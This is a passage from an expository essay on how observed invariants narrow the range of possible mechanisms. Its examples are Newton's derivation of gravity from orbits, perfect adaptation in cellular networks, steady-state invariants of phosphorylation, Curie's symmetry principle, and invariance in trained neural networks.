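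Even a direct measurement of this kind is compatible with a class of possible causes. Barlukova and Rouzine (2021), in *The evolutionary origin of the universal distribution of mutation fitness effect*, show by mathematics and simulation that in large populations an exponential distribution of fitness effects among beneficial mutations emerges in the long run, whatever the initial distribution across sites in the genome. A biologist who finds an exponential tail in an evolved strain has learned something about the inside of the system, but she cannot infer the starting distribution from it.

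## How further invariants narrow the class: orbits and cells

The investigator with the modulo 5 box went from 5²⁵ possible functions to one by adding findings one at a time. Isaac Newton used much the same method to argue for the law of gravitation in his *Principia* (1687), and biologists now use it to study the chemical circuits inside cells. Scientists in both fields took rival mechanisms seriously, so we can see how many each finding ruled out and which ones remained.

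### Equal areas and the direction of the force

In 1609 Johannes Kepler reported that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A planet moves faster when it is near the Sun and slower when it is far away, and the two changes compensate exactly. If r is the distance from the Sun and θ the angle around it, the line sweeps out area at the rate

½r² dθ/dt = h/2,

where h is a constant for each planet. This makes the rate a conserved quantity, like the energy of the pendulum.

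Newton worked out what kind of force would have this effect. He divided the time into short, equal intervals and treated the force as a sudden tug towards the Sun at the end of each. Without the tugs, the planet would move the same distance along a straight line in every interval. The triangles joining these distances to the Sun would have equal areas, because they have equal bases and the same height. A tug towards the Sun shifts the planet's next position parallel to the line between the Sun and the point where the tug occurred. That line is one side of the next triangle, and moving a triangle's tip parallel to the opposite side doesn't change its area. So the areas stay equal, and Newton then let the intervals shrink until the tugs merged into a continuous force.

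The proof does not depend on the strength of the tug. The areas would still be equal if the Sun's pull grew with distance, if it were a push, or if its strength changed from day to day, so equal areas give no information about the law of the force. They do show that the force acts along the line between the planet and the Sun, because Newton also proved the converse, that any sideways component would speed up or slow down the sweeping. Given Newton's laws of motion, equal areas about the Sun rule out Kepler's idea that the rotating Sun pushes the planets along their orbits.

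### How far the orbit turns

To find the law, Newton looked at where a planet comes nearest to the Sun and where it is farthest away. Suppose that the inward acceleration at distance r is f(r) = kr^(n−3), so that n = 1 gives an inverse-square force. The distance then obeys

d²r/dt² = h²/r³ − f(r).

On a circular orbit of radius a the two terms on the right are equal. If something nudges the planet to a slightly different distance a + s, working out the change in each term gives

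d²s/dt² = −n (f(a)/a) s.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The planet swings in and out at a frequency of √n times √(f(a)/a) and goes around the Sun at a frequency of √(f(a)/a). It therefore makes √n swings per revolution and turns through 180°/√n as it moves from its nearest point to its farthest.

| Force varies as | n | Angle from nearest to farthest point |
|---|---|---|
| r | 4 | 90° |
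| the same at every distance | 3 | about 104° |
| 1/r | 2 | about 127° |
| 1/r² | 1 | 180° |
| 1/r^2.75 | 1/4 | 360° |

A planet's farthest point from the Sun lies almost exactly opposite its nearest, and the nearest point hardly moves from one revolution to the next. Among forces that vary as a power of distance, only the inverse-square force produces this pattern. A force proportional to distance also produces a fixed ellipse, but with the Sun at its centre, so the planet would come nearest to the Sun twice in every revolution.

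The test is sensitive because the turning adds up over many revolutions. If gravity weakened as the 2.1 power of distance, a planet's nearest point to the Sun would move forward by about 19.5° in each revolution, and astronomers would have noticed long before Newton. Newton could also get the same law from Kepler's finding that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance, but that requires comparing different planets, while the turning can be measured on one.

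As with the shopper's apples and oranges, the conclusion depends on background assumptions. A single near-circular orbit that doesn't turn shows only how steeply the force changes near that orbit's distance. To conclude that the force follows an inverse square everywhere, Newton needed either to assume a single power law or to have several planets at different distances, which he did.

### Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds

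Some orbits do turn. The point in the Moon's orbit nearest Earth advances by about 3° per revolution, and Newton calculated that a force weakening with distance to the power 2 4/243 would produce this. He didn't adopt that law, because he thought the Sun's pull disturbed the Moon's orbit. So a turning orbit could mean either a different force law or the pull of another body, and the size of the turn alone doesn't show which.

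Astronomers faced the same choice over Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun advances by about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these, leaving 43 unexplained. Urbain Le Verrier, who had found an earlier version of the discrepancy in 1859, suggested unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. This was reasonable, since he had predicted Neptune's position from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent instead, from 2 to about 2.00000016. By the formula 180°/√n, this change advances the nearest point by about a tenth of an arcsecond per revolution, which is enough because Mercury makes about 415 revolutions a century.

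Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the same 43 arcseconds in 1915 without any adjustable constant. The residual alone could not distinguish the three explanations, because each accounted for it. Observers searched for the inner planet and didn't find it. Hall's exponent would have turned other orbits too, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's orbit, published in 1903, ruled it out. Einstein's theory also predicted how much starlight bends near the Sun.

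### The cause of gravity and Noether's theorem

Newton had found a law that is invariant in Woodward's sense, but he did not know how the Sun acts on a planet across empty space. In the second edition of the *Principia* (1713), he declined to guess, writing that he did not "feign hypotheses".

Later in the century Georges-Louis Le Sage proposed a mechanism for gravity in which tiny particles stream through space from every direction. Two bodies shade each other from the stream, so each receives fewer impacts on the side that faces the other, and the impacts on the far side push them together. The push weakens as the inverse square of distance because the share of the sky that each body covers shrinks at that rate. Physicists eventually rejected the idea, but only because the particles would also slow the planets down and heat them. Orbits that match an inverse-square force cannot show what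 produces the force. A model can even predict orbits well without using that force, as researchers have since found with a neural network trained on orbits.

Emmy Noether's theorem of 1918 explains why so many forces share the equal-area law. It applies to systems whose laws follow from an action, a number that physicists assign to every path a system might take. The actual path is one for which small variations leave the action unchanged to first order. Noether proved that whenever a continuous transformation, such as a rotation through any angle, leaves the action unchanged, some quantity stays constant over time. For a planet of mass m the action is the sum over time of

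L = ½m(dr/dt)² + ½mr²(dθ/dt)² − V(r),

where V(r) is the potential energy. The angle θ itself does not appear in this expression, only its rate of change, so rotating the whole orbit makes no difference. The corresponding constant is mr² dθ/dt, the angular momentum, which is Kepler's area rate multiplied by 2m.

The argument works for every V(r). Equal areas are therefore evidence that the force has no preferred direction around the Sun, a symmetry shared by every central force that depends only on distance. The orbit's direction stays fixed because of a further conserved quantity, a vector that points from the Sun to the planet's point of closest approach. This quantity corresponds to a less obvious symmetry, which mixes positions with velocities. An inverse-square force has this symmetry, but most other central forces do not. Noether's theorem thus explains why Newton's finding about fixed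 orbits narrows down the force law more than his finding about equal areas does, since fewer laws have the symmetry that keeps an orbit fixed. However, the theorem takes V as given, so it doesn't help settle the question between Le Sage and his critics.

### Perfect adaptation

Cell biologists study an invariant called perfect adaptation that, like equal areas, is easy to find and shared by many systems. A system shows perfect adaptation if its output returns to its previous level after any lasting change in input. For instance, when someone adds a nutrient to water containing *E. coli*, the bacteria change how often they turn while swimming. If the new concentration stays constant, they soon go back to turning as often as before. If u is a constant input and y is the output, y approaches the same value for every u as time passes.

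The sealed box that always shows 0 would pass this test, so biologists also require the output to respond before it returns. In *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009) looked for every simple network that can do both. Their networks have three kinds of enzyme. Enzyme A receives the input, C gives the output, and B can influence either of them. Each enzyme may activate, deactivate or have no effect on another, and may also act on itself.

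Accounts of the search differ on how many networks it covered. Three enzymes have nine possible links, each of which can be positive, negative or absent, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 networks. Bhattacharya, Raman and Tangirala (2022), in *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches*, describe the search as covering all of these, but Ma and colleagues report 16,038. The difference consists of networks in which the input cannot reach the output, because the direct link from A to C is missing and so is at least one of the links from A to B and from B to C. Five of the nine ways to fill those last two links leave at least one absent, and the remaining six links can take any of 3⁶ = 729 forms, giving 5 × 729 = 3,645 networks. Skataric and Sontag (2012), in *A Characterization of Scale Invariant Responses in Enzymatic Networks*, give the same figure,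 and *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* also goes from 19,683 to 16,038 by the same exclusion.

Ma and colleagues gave each network 10,000 random sets of rate constants, raised the input by 20% and followed the output. A version of a network passed if its output at first changed by more than 20% and then settled within 2% of its starting value. Only about 0.01% of the 160 million versions passed. The researchers counted a network as robust if more than ten of its 10,000 versions passed. Of the 395 robust networks, 166 belong to one family and 229 to a second.

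The 166 use negative feedback through B. In the simplest case, when the enzymes that act on B are working at full capacity, B changes at the rate

dB/dt = k(C − C*),

where C* is a fixed number. B can stop changing only when C equals C*. The input doesn't appear in this equation, so it cannot affect where C settles, although it does affect how much B it takes to hold C there. Engineers call this integral control, because B adds up the error in C over time. Many household heating controllers do the same with temperature.

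The other 229 use an incoherent feedforward loop, in which the input affects the output by two routes with opposite signs. A raises C directly and also raises B, which lowers C. If the amount of B is proportional to that of A, the two effects grow together and C settles at the same level whatever the input. In the simplest version C doesn't affect B, so nothing in the circuit corrects an error in the output.

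Of the 16,038 networks, 11,070 contain a negative feedback loop, but most of these do not adapt. In the small feedback networks that do, the output must act back through B and not directly on A. A biologist who knows only that a cell adapts still can't tell whether it uses feedback or feedforward, which is usually what she wants to know.

### Why there are only two families

The search could have missed some networks, since its random samples covered less than 4% of the space of rate constants, as Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler (2009) point out in *Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection*. A later and quite different search, in *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data*, favoured the simplest networks and recovered 31 of the 395, all from the same two families. This is only mild evidence that no third family exists, because a method that prefers simple networks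 would be unlikely to find an unusual one.

The better evidence is algebraic. Let f_B and f_C be the rates at which B and C change, given the amounts of all three enzymes. For a small change in input to leave the resting level of C unaltered, Ma and colleagues show that a three-enzyme network must satisfy

(∂f_B/∂A)(∂f_C/∂B) − (∂f_B/∂B)(∂f_C/∂A) = 0.

Each ∂ term measures how strongly one enzyme affects the rate of change of another, or of itself. A difference of two products can be zero because both are zero or because they cancel. In the feedback family, B's rate of change does not depend on B, so the second product is zero, and so is the first. In the feedforward family, neither product is zero, and they cancel.

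Real cells have far more than three interacting molecules, and the condition for a large network can have a huge number of terms. Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, proved that the same two possibilities recur. They divide the terms into the smallest groups that each add up to zero independently. Each group is either a single term that contains a zero or several non-zero terms that cancel. The single terms correspond to opposer modules, which work by feedback. The cancelling groups correspond to balancer modules, which work by parallel routes. Every network that adapts without fine-tuning can be built from these two types of module.

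(Readers who go on to Bhattacharya and colleagues should know that their paper swaps the two names, a mistake that Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures*, correct.)

Araujo and Liotta connect their proof with the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established for control systems in the 1970s. Under this principle, a controller that cancels some class of disturbances exactly, and continues to do so when its own parameters drift a little, must contain a model of the process generating the disturbances. "Model" here means only a part whose equations match those of the process. A constant disturbance comes from the simplest possible process, one whose rate of change is zero, and the matching part is an integrator like B in the feedback family. To cancel a steady hum, the controller would need a part that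 oscillates at the hum's frequency.

The 2018 theorem covers networks with one input and one output under a constant disturbance, and it assumes the network is stable. It is a strong result within those limits, but infinitely many networks remain compatible with adaptation. An opposer module can contain several interlocking feedback loops, and a balancer module can have feedback loops inside its parallel routes. Identifying the circuit a particular cell uses therefore requires measuring something besides adaptation.

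### Three circuits and a change of scale

*Cumulative dose responses for adapting biological systems* (Gupta and Sontag, 2025) shows how further measurements can distinguish three of the most familiar circuits. Each has an input u, an output y and one other molecule x, which controls the output. Greek letters stand for positive constants.

| Circuit | How x changes | How y changes | Where y settles |
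|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (feedforward) | dx/dt = αu − δx | dy/dt = βu − γxy | βδ/(αγ) |
| Production (feedforward) | dx/dt = αu − δx | dy/dt = βu/x − γy | βδ/(αγ) |
| Feedback | dx/dt = x(αy − δ) | dy/dt = βu/x − γy | δ/α |

In the removal circuit x speeds up the destruction of y, and in the production circuit it slows the making of y. In the feedback circuit x also slows the making of y, but y in turn controls how fast x grows. (The equations in the paper have K + x in place of x in the denominators, and adaptation is perfect when K is 0.)

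The last column does not contain u, so all three circuits adapt. If every constant equals 1, they also share the same resting state, with x = u and y = 1. An experimenter who measured the resting levels of both molecules at many inputs could not tell the circuits apart, even though one of those molecules is internal to the system. She would have to measure how the levels change before they come to rest.

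Suppose a cell has adapted to an input of 1 and the input jumps to 2. In another run, the cell has adapted to 10 and the input jumps to 20. Some biological systems respond identically in both cases because their response depends only on the ratio of the new input to the old. Biologists call this scale invariance or fold-change detection. In the production and feedback circuits, y depends on u and x only through the ratio u/x, which doesn't change when both are multiplied by the same number. The equation for x also keeps its form, since every term in it is multiplied by that number. So y follows the same course over time in both runs.

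The removal circuit fails this test. With all the constants equal to 1, y starts to rise at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 in the first run and 20 − 10 = 10 in the second. Both outputs eventually return to 1, but along different curves. A cell that adapts and is scale-invariant could therefore have the production circuit or the feedback circuit, but not the removal circuit.

How much scale invariance excludes depends on the candidate mechanisms. Skataric and Sontag applied an approximate version of the test to the three-enzyme networks of Ma and colleagues and found that only 21 of the 16,038 could pass. All 21 contained an incoherent feedforward loop, with a negative feedback loop nested inside it. Scale invariance therefore points towards feedforward among those networks, but among the three circuits in the table it removes one of the feedforward circuits and keeps the feedback circuit. Both results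 hold because the two cases differ in the set M of mechanisms under consideration and in the equations for how one molecule acts on another.

### Cumulative output and the T-cell data

Gupta and Sontag's new test uses the total output up to some time T,

z(T) = ∫₀ᵀ y(t) dt,

and compares it across different doses u. It is often the easier quantity to measure, because many cells release molecules that pile up in the surrounding fluid. One would expect a larger dose to give a larger total, and the question is whether that has to be so.

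For the production circuit a short argument shows that it does. Let p = u/x. The equations become

dp/dt = p(δ − αp) and dy/dt = βp − γy.

The dose u now appears only in the starting value of p, which increases with u. Two solutions of the equation for p can never cross, so a larger dose keeps p, and with it the output y, larger at every moment. The total output is therefore larger too.

The removal circuit is harder, because a larger dose can lower its output at a given moment. A large dose makes y rise sharply, but it also produces more x, which then destroys y faster. Gupta and Sontag prove that the total output up to any time T still rises with the dose. When x starts at a low level, increasing the dose raises the output at first and lowers it after a single switch. They show that the gain exceeds the loss over infinite time, so it must also exceed the loss up to every earlier time. A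 separate argument covers higher starting levels of x.

In the feedback circuit the total can fall as the dose rises. Dividing the equation for x by x and adding up over time, again with all the constants equal to 1, gives

∫₀ᵀ (y − 1) dt = ln x(T) − ln x(0).

The level of x is thus a running total of the output's excess over its resting level. Given enough time, x settles at u, so the final total increases with the dose. But after a large jump in input, x can overshoot and push y below its resting level for a while. The size and timing of the overshoot depend on the dose, so at a fixed time, a larger dose may have produced a smaller total.

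Gupta and Sontag prove that this cannot happen when the jump is small enough. If the circuit starts at rest with an input of 1, their condition guarantees a rising total for doses up to about 5.8. For larger doses they rely on numerical simulation, in which the total first fails to rise at a dose of about 220. The figure of 220 was computed for one choice of constants, but it suggests that an experimenter would need to test a wide range of doses to see the effect.

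The test came from an experiment on human T cells, the immune cells that recognise infected and cancerous cells. Trendel and colleagues, including Sontag, fixed a cancer-related molecule to plates at a range of constant concentrations. Every hour for eight hours, they measured the cumulative amount of the signalling protein TNF-α that the cells had released. Averaged over three repeats, this amount went up and down as the concentration increased, and more so at later times, as it does in simulations of the feedback circuit. If the choice is between the three circuits in the table, this result rules out both feedforward circuits and leaves the feedback circuit.

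The earlier steps picked out circuits that share adaptation and scale invariance with the cells. The last step uses the rising total, a property that both feedforward circuits must have but the cells apparently lack. If a mechanism entails a property and a good experiment shows that the property is absent, that result rules it out, whatever else the mechanism may explain.

The conclusion about T cells is provisional. The experimenters could measure only the accumulated protein, so Gupta and Sontag had to estimate the output from differences between hourly readings. They call these estimates very rough, and some are negative. The estimates suggest that the output returns to the same level at every dose and follows much the same course at the higher doses, so adaptation and scale invariance look plausible. More important, the theorem covers only three idealised circuits with two variables each.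 Trendel and colleagues had already suggested that a feedforward circuit with a threshold might fit the data, and nobody has proved a comparable result for feedforward networks in general. The data count against two simple models and favour a third, but they do not show that T cells use feedback.

### Rewriting feedforward as feedback

Gupta and Sontag note that one can rewrite feedforward circuits that adapt as integral feedback by changing the variables, which seems to threaten the distinction between the two. They add that the new variables may have no physical interpretation.

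The production circuit gives a simple example. With the constants equal to 1, define a new variable w = ln x − y. Its rate of change is

dw/dt = (u/x − 1) − (u/x − y) = y − 1.

So w adds up the error in the output, as an integral controller should. The equation for y becomes dy/dt = u e^(−w−y) − y, so a higher w lowers y. The circuit that had no feedback now has a feedback loop, although its input and output behave exactly as before. In the feedback circuit, ln x obeys the same rule as w. Both circuits contain an integrator, as the internal model principle leads us to expect, so finding an integrator in the equations cannot by itself show which circuit a cell has.

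In deciding which description is the physical one, whether the equations still hold when someone intervenes on one variable matters more than whether the variables are amounts of actual molecules. Looking for amounts of molecules is a good rule of thumb, but physicists treat pressure and temperature as real although neither is an amount of any molecule.

Suppose an experimenter holds y at 2 by continually adding just enough of it from outside. In the feedback circuit, x then grows without limit, as expected from dx/dt = x(2 − 1). In the rewritten production circuit, dw/dt = y − 1 implies that w should keep rising at a rate of 1. But x in that circuit depends only on u, so it settles down, and with y fixed, w = ln x − y settles too. The equation for w was true of the undisturbed circuit but fails once someone controls y, while the original equation for x still holds. By Woodward's standard,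 the version with x describes the mechanism, and the version with w correctly summarises its normal behaviour.

A less drastic experiment would also work, such as using a drug to double γ, the rate at which y breaks down. According to the table, y would then settle at half its former level in either feedforward circuit but return to δ/α in the feedback circuit. Gupta and Sontag describe this practical advantage of feedback, since only feedback can correct a disturbance to the output itself. A similar experiment could be a more direct way to investigate T cells than comparing totals across doses, if somebody can change the breakdown or release of the signalling protein without disturbing the rest of the cell.

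### Steady-state invariants

All these experiments required observing a cell while it responded, or interfering with it. Sometimes measurements at rest are enough, if they relate several molecules to one another. The biologist Jeremy Gunawardena and his colleagues have found invariants of this kind for enzymes that switch proteins on and off.

Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to particular sites on a protein, and phosphatases are enzymes that remove them. When a protein has two sites, biochemists want to know whether the kinase attaches one phosphate each time it binds the protein or can attach both before letting go. They call the first kind of enzyme distributive and the second processive.

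It is easiest to begin with a protein whose sites fill in a fixed order, so that it has zero, one or two phosphates. Write S₀, S₁ and S₂ for the amounts of each form, E for the free kinase and F for the free phosphatase. If both enzymes are distributive, then at steady state the traffic up each step must equal the traffic down:

a₁E S₀ = b₁F S₁ and a₂E S₁ = b₂F S₂.

Here a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are constants that depend on the enzymes. Dividing one equation by the other removes E and F and leaves

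S₁²/(S₀S₂) = a₁b₂/(a₂b₁).

The ratio on the left is the same however much protein or enzyme the biochemist puts in, and whatever mixture she starts from. She can test this by repeating the experiment with different amounts and checking whether the ratio changes, and she doesn't need to know the constants to do so.

If the kinase sometimes attaches both phosphates at once, there is also a direct route from S₀ to S₂. When all the constants equal 1, including the one for the new route, the ratio becomes 4r/(1 + 2r), where r = E/F. It is nearly 2 when kinase is plentiful, 1.33 when r is 1, and about 0.04 when r is 0.01. When kinase is scarce, it rarely meets its substrate. A distributive enzyme needs two meetings to produce S₂ and a processive one needs only one, so S₂ is much more common than the distributive model allows.

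No known pair of enzymes follows a strict order in both directions, so Manrai and Gunawardena (2008), in *The Geometry of Multisite Phosphorylation*, dropped that assumption. The protein then has four forms, S₀₀, S₀₁, S₁₀ and S₁₁, where each digit shows whether one of the sites carries a phosphate. Their model has twelve chemical species and twenty rate constants, and they used computer algebra to eliminate everything except the four forms. If both enzymes are distributive, every steady state satisfies

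a S₀₁² + b S₀₁S₁₀ + c S₁₀² = d S₀₀S₁₁,

where a, b, c and d depend only on the rate constants. After division by S₀₀S₁₁, each experiment gives a point with three coordinates, and all the points must lie on one plane. Any three points lie on a plane, so the fourth experiment is the first real test.

If either enzyme is processive, the points leave the plane, and the relative amount of kinase at which they approach the origin (where all three coordinates are zero) shows which enzyme is responsible. They approach it when kinase is scarce relative to phosphatase if the kinase is processive, when kinase is plentiful if the phosphatase is processive, and at both extremes if both are. This holds for all positive rate constants, so the biochemist can distinguish four mechanisms without measuring any of the constants.

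Adaptation could not do this because it concerns only the resting level of the output, which both feedback and feedforward can hold fixed. *invariants and network structure*, a page from Gunawardena's group, describes the simplest kind of steady-state invariant as [X] = a, where a molecule has the same concentration in every steady state. The two-site invariant constrains four concentrations together, and its form comes from the list of reactions. Adding a direct reaction between S₀₀ and S₁₁ changes the algebra, and the invariant no longer holds. Observing adaptation leaves the odds between feedback and feedforward unchanged. The probability that the measured points fall on a plane is near 1 if both enzymes are distributive and near 0 otherwise, provided the experiments cover a wide enough range of enzyme levels and the measurements are precise.

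The plane still defines a class of mechanisms, because it is compatible with every set of rate constants. Manrai and Gunawardena also report that their conclusions stay the same if the enzyme forms a separate complex with the protein for each possible product. But the plane does answer the question of how many sites an enzyme modifies per encounter, which biochemists were asking before anyone had found the invariant.

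How far to trust it depends on the model's other assumptions, such as that reaction rates are proportional to concentrations and that the supply of phosphate stays constant. Manrai and Gunawardena tested the geometry only on simulated enzymes with randomly chosen rate constants. If measured points lay off the plane, the enzyme might be processive or one of those assumptions might be wrong. A steady drift towards the origin as the amount of kinase fell would suggest a processive kinase, while scatter in no particular direction would be more reason to doubt the model or the measurements.

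## Whether symmetric behaviour shows a symmetric mechanism

The display of the sealed box stays the same when the investigator swaps the two numbers, but this does not show that the parts inside are arranged symmetrically, such as with a matching wheel for each dial. Even a symmetric arrangement would leave many mechanisms open. Physicists have a well-known principle connecting the symmetry of causes with the symmetry of effects, but it does not support inferring a symmetric mechanism from symmetric behaviour.

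### Curie's principle

In 1894 the physicist Pierre Curie published a paper on how the symmetry of a material, such as a crystal, limits the electric and magnetic effects that can occur in it. *Which Curie's Principle?* (Castellani and Ismael, 2016) sets out his conclusions that the symmetries of the causes must appear in the effects, and that any asymmetry in the effects must already be in the causes. These conclusions are logically equivalent, because if symmetric causes always have symmetric effects, an asymmetric effect must have an asymmetric cause.

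Neither version implies the converse, that a symmetric effect must have a symmetric cause. Curie added that the converse fails in practice, because effects can be more symmetric than their causes. For example, a jagged stone dropped into a pond makes ripples that soon become nearly circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) describes a case from particle physics, where a theory that covers only low energies and leaves out the heavier particles can have "accidental" symmetries that the deeper theory lacks.

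Curie's use of the principle shows how to reason correctly from effects. *Curie's Principle* (Ismael, 1997) reconstructs his argument about the symmetry of an electric field. Two round plates with opposite charges face each other. The arrangement looks the same after a turn about the line through their centres, or after reflection in any plane containing that line. An arrow along the line has the same symmetries. The field between the plates is an effect of the plates, so it must have at least these symmetries. To rule out any others, Curie considered a charge placed in the field. The field exerts a force on the charge in one direction, and a force has only the symmetry of an arrow. Since the field is now the cause, it can't have any symmetry that the force lacks. Curie could therefore limit the symmetry of the field only by finding an effect less symmetric than the field might have been.

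### Two units that add up

Suppose the box contains two units. One computes 0.7x + 0.2y, the other computes 0.3x + 0.8y, and the display shows their sum.

| Inputs | 0.7x + 0.2y | 0.3x + 0.8y | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 10, y = 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| x = 0, y = 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The display always shows x + y, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it. The units that produce this sum, 0.7x + 0.2y and 0.3x + 0.8y, would be symmetric if swapping the inputs gave the same pair, in either order. But swapping turns the first unit into 0.2x + 0.7y, which matches neither original unit. The first unit weights x more than y by 0.5, the second weights y more than x by 0.5, and these differences cancel in the sum. If someone removes the second unit, the display shows 7 when x is 10 and y is 0, but 2 when the inputs are swapped.

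Most pairs with a symmetric sum have asymmetric parts, as this one does. For units ax + by and cx + dy, the sum is symmetric whenever a + c = b + d. The parts are symmetric only if each unit treats the inputs alike (a = b and c = d) or the units are mirror images (a = d and b = c). Each of these arrangements requires two equations to hold, while a symmetric sum requires only one. Someone who picked three of the weights at random and chose the fourth to make the sum symmetric would almost never get symmetric parts.

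The map β, which takes each mechanism to its behaviour, shows where the inference goes wrong. Let T be the operation of swapping the inputs. Swapping the wires behind the dials of a mechanism m gives a new mechanism T(m), whose behaviour is the old behaviour with the inputs swapped:

β(T(m)) = T(β(m)).

If the mechanism is symmetric (T(m) = m), then its behaviour is symmetric too (T(β(m)) = β(m)). But symmetric behaviour implies only that β(T(m)) = β(m), which means that the box would behave the same with its wires swapped. To conclude that T(m) = m, the investigator would have to know that m is the only mechanism with this behaviour, and usually it isn't.

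### Whether the principle is a truth of logic

The argument from a symmetric mechanism to symmetric behaviour has the same form as a proof of Curie's principle that the philosopher Alan Chalmers gave in 1970. Suppose a law f determines the effect E from the cause C, so that E = f(C). Suppose also that the law respects the transformation T, which means that transforming the cause and then applying the law gives the same result as applying the law and then transforming the effect. If T leaves the cause unchanged,

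T(E) = T(f(C)) = f(T(C)) = f(C) = E.

Chalmers applied Curie's principle to earlier and later states of a system, and most later writers have done the same. Castellani and Ismael point out that Curie was mainly interested in features that exist together, such as a crystal's structure and its electrical properties. A box's wiring and its behaviour are closer to Curie's cases.

In *Curie's Principle and spontaneous symmetry breaking*, Earman takes the principle to be that if the laws are deterministic and respect a symmetry, and the initial state has that symmetry, then the final state has it too. He calls this "virtually analytic", meaning true almost by definition. He thinks it is still useful, because anyone who finds an unexpected asymmetry knows that it came from the initial state, from the laws or from a failure of determinism.

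Ismael makes the stronger claim that the principle is necessarily true wherever one thing determines another. Norton replies in *Curie's Truism* (2016) that determinism isn't enough, since a deterministic law could assign an asymmetric effect to every symmetric cause. Galileo's law of falling bodies is a realistic example. The state of a ball moving horizontally looks the same after any rotation about its direction of travel, yet its path curves downwards because the law itself picks out that direction. A physicist can restore the principle by counting the gravitational field as part of the cause, but Norton argues that no higher principle requires this. He concludes that whether the principle holds depends on what we decide to call the cause.

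Ismael's proof avoids such cases because she requires a formulation of the law in which everything that makes a difference appears explicitly in the cause. Castellani and Ismael add that some physical difference between up and down has to enter the account, wherever one puts it. This seems right, and so does Norton's point that the principle doesn't say where to put it. If the display of a box changes when its inputs are swapped, the asymmetry might lie in the units or in the way the box combines their results. (A similar freedom exists in causal diagrams. Kinney (2021), in *Curie's principle and causal graphs*, shows that they imply a version of the principle under one definition of symmetry but not under another.)

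*The simple failure of Curie's principle* (Roberts 2013) gives a counterexample that uses time reversal. A weight on a compressed spring starts at rest. Reversing time would reverse the weight's momentum, which is zero, so the initial state is symmetric. A moment later the weight is moving, so reversing time would change its state. The laws are deterministic, and physicists regard them as symmetric under time reversal, since a film of the weight run backwards also shows a possible motion. So all three of Earman's conditions seem to hold, but the conclusion is false.

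Chalmers's proof fails at the step T(f(C)) = f(T(C)). Letting the system run for one second and then reversing its state gives the state one second before the reversed starting state, not one second after it. Roberts considers excluding time reversal from the symmetries, or redefining what it means for a law to respect it, but objects that both would depart from standard physics. Castellani and Ismael reply that the standard usage is the problem, because a state that includes momentum already contains information about where the weight will go next. They would count only its position. Both sides accept the proof when its conditions hold, so their disagreement is largely about what to call a symmetry. Settling it either way would not justify inferring a symmetric cause from a symmetric effect.

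### Chance and instability

Determinism matters to the principle because it ensures that a cause has only one possible effect. A radioactive atom can be in a perfectly round state and still emit a particle in one particular direction. Ismael and Norton note that the symmetry reappears if we take the effect to be the probability of each direction, since every direction is equally likely. Ismael considers this the proper way to apply the principle to chance events, while Norton sees it as another example of our freedom to choose what counts as the effect.

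Spontaneous symmetry breaking looks like a more serious problem, because it can occur under deterministic laws. In an example that Earman takes from Daniel Greenberger, a bead slides without friction on a hoop that spins about its vertical diameter. While the hoop spins slowly, the bead can rest stably only at the bottom. Above the critical rate √(g/R), where R is the hoop's radius, the bottom becomes unstable and a stable resting place appears on each side. For a hoop with a 10-centimetre radius, the critical rate is about 1.6 turns per second. At twice that rate, the resting places are about 76° from the bottom. The set-up is symmetric between left and right, yet above the critical rate we expect to find the bead on one side.

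Earman answers that a bead exactly at the bottom and exactly at rest would stay there however fast the hoop turned. Real beads are always slightly off centre or slightly in motion, and above the critical rate these differences grow. Ismael explains most physical cases the same way, although she thinks the buckling of a perfectly loaded column may be a matter of chance.

The principle still holds, but it becomes less informative. A biologist who watches a nearly spherical frog egg develop into a frog can infer that the egg, its surroundings or the laws were asymmetric, or that chance played a part. But any asymmetry may have been too small to notice beforehand.

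### Built-in and learned invariance

Engineers who want a neural network to give the same answer for a picture and a rotated copy of it have two main options. They can build the invariance in by making parts of the network share weights, which are adjustable numbers like the 0.7 and 0.2 in the two-unit box. Or they can train an ordinary network on pictures in many orientations, a method called data augmentation.

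The two-unit box shows how the results can differ. Suppose someone trains ax + by and cx + dy until their sum equals x + y. At each step, the usual training method changes every weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Since a and c both multiply x, they affect the sum equally and always change by the same amount. The same is true of b and d, which both multiply y, so the differences a − c and b − d never change. If the units start as 0.4x and 0.6y, training adds 0.3 to both a and c and 0.2 to both b and d, which gives 0.7x + 0.2y and 0.3x + 0.8y, the asymmetric pair from before.

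Training made the sum symmetric but left the individual units asymmetric. If the starting weights are random and neither input is favoured, the mirror-image outcome is equally likely. The distribution of possible trained networks is then symmetric, like the directions of the emitted particle, although almost no individual network is. If an engineer instead makes the units share weights, with d = a and c = b, the sum is (a + b)(x + y), which is symmetric even before training.

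Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, compared the two approaches on small images of handwritten digits. They used quarter turns in one set of experiments and sideways shifts in another, and left out the digit 9 because it looks like an upside-down 6. Their networks had five layers and about 230,000 weights. In the built-in version, the first layer applied the same weights to every transformed copy of an image and pooled the results. Turning the image only changed the order of the copies, so the pooled result stayed the same. All the networks trained on transformed images, and a third group was also penalised whenever a transformation changed its output.

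| Network | Accuracy with turns | Change in raw scores with turns | Saliency similarity with turns | Accuracy with shifts | Saliency similarity with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 | 96.6% | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 | 96.2% | 0.57 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 | 93.1% | 0.95 |

The raw scores are the numbers a network assigns to each digit before converting them to probabilities. The table gives half the squared distance between the scores for an image and those for its rotated copy. Saliency maps mark the pixels that most affect a decision, and the similarity is 1 if the marked pixels rotate or shift along with the image.

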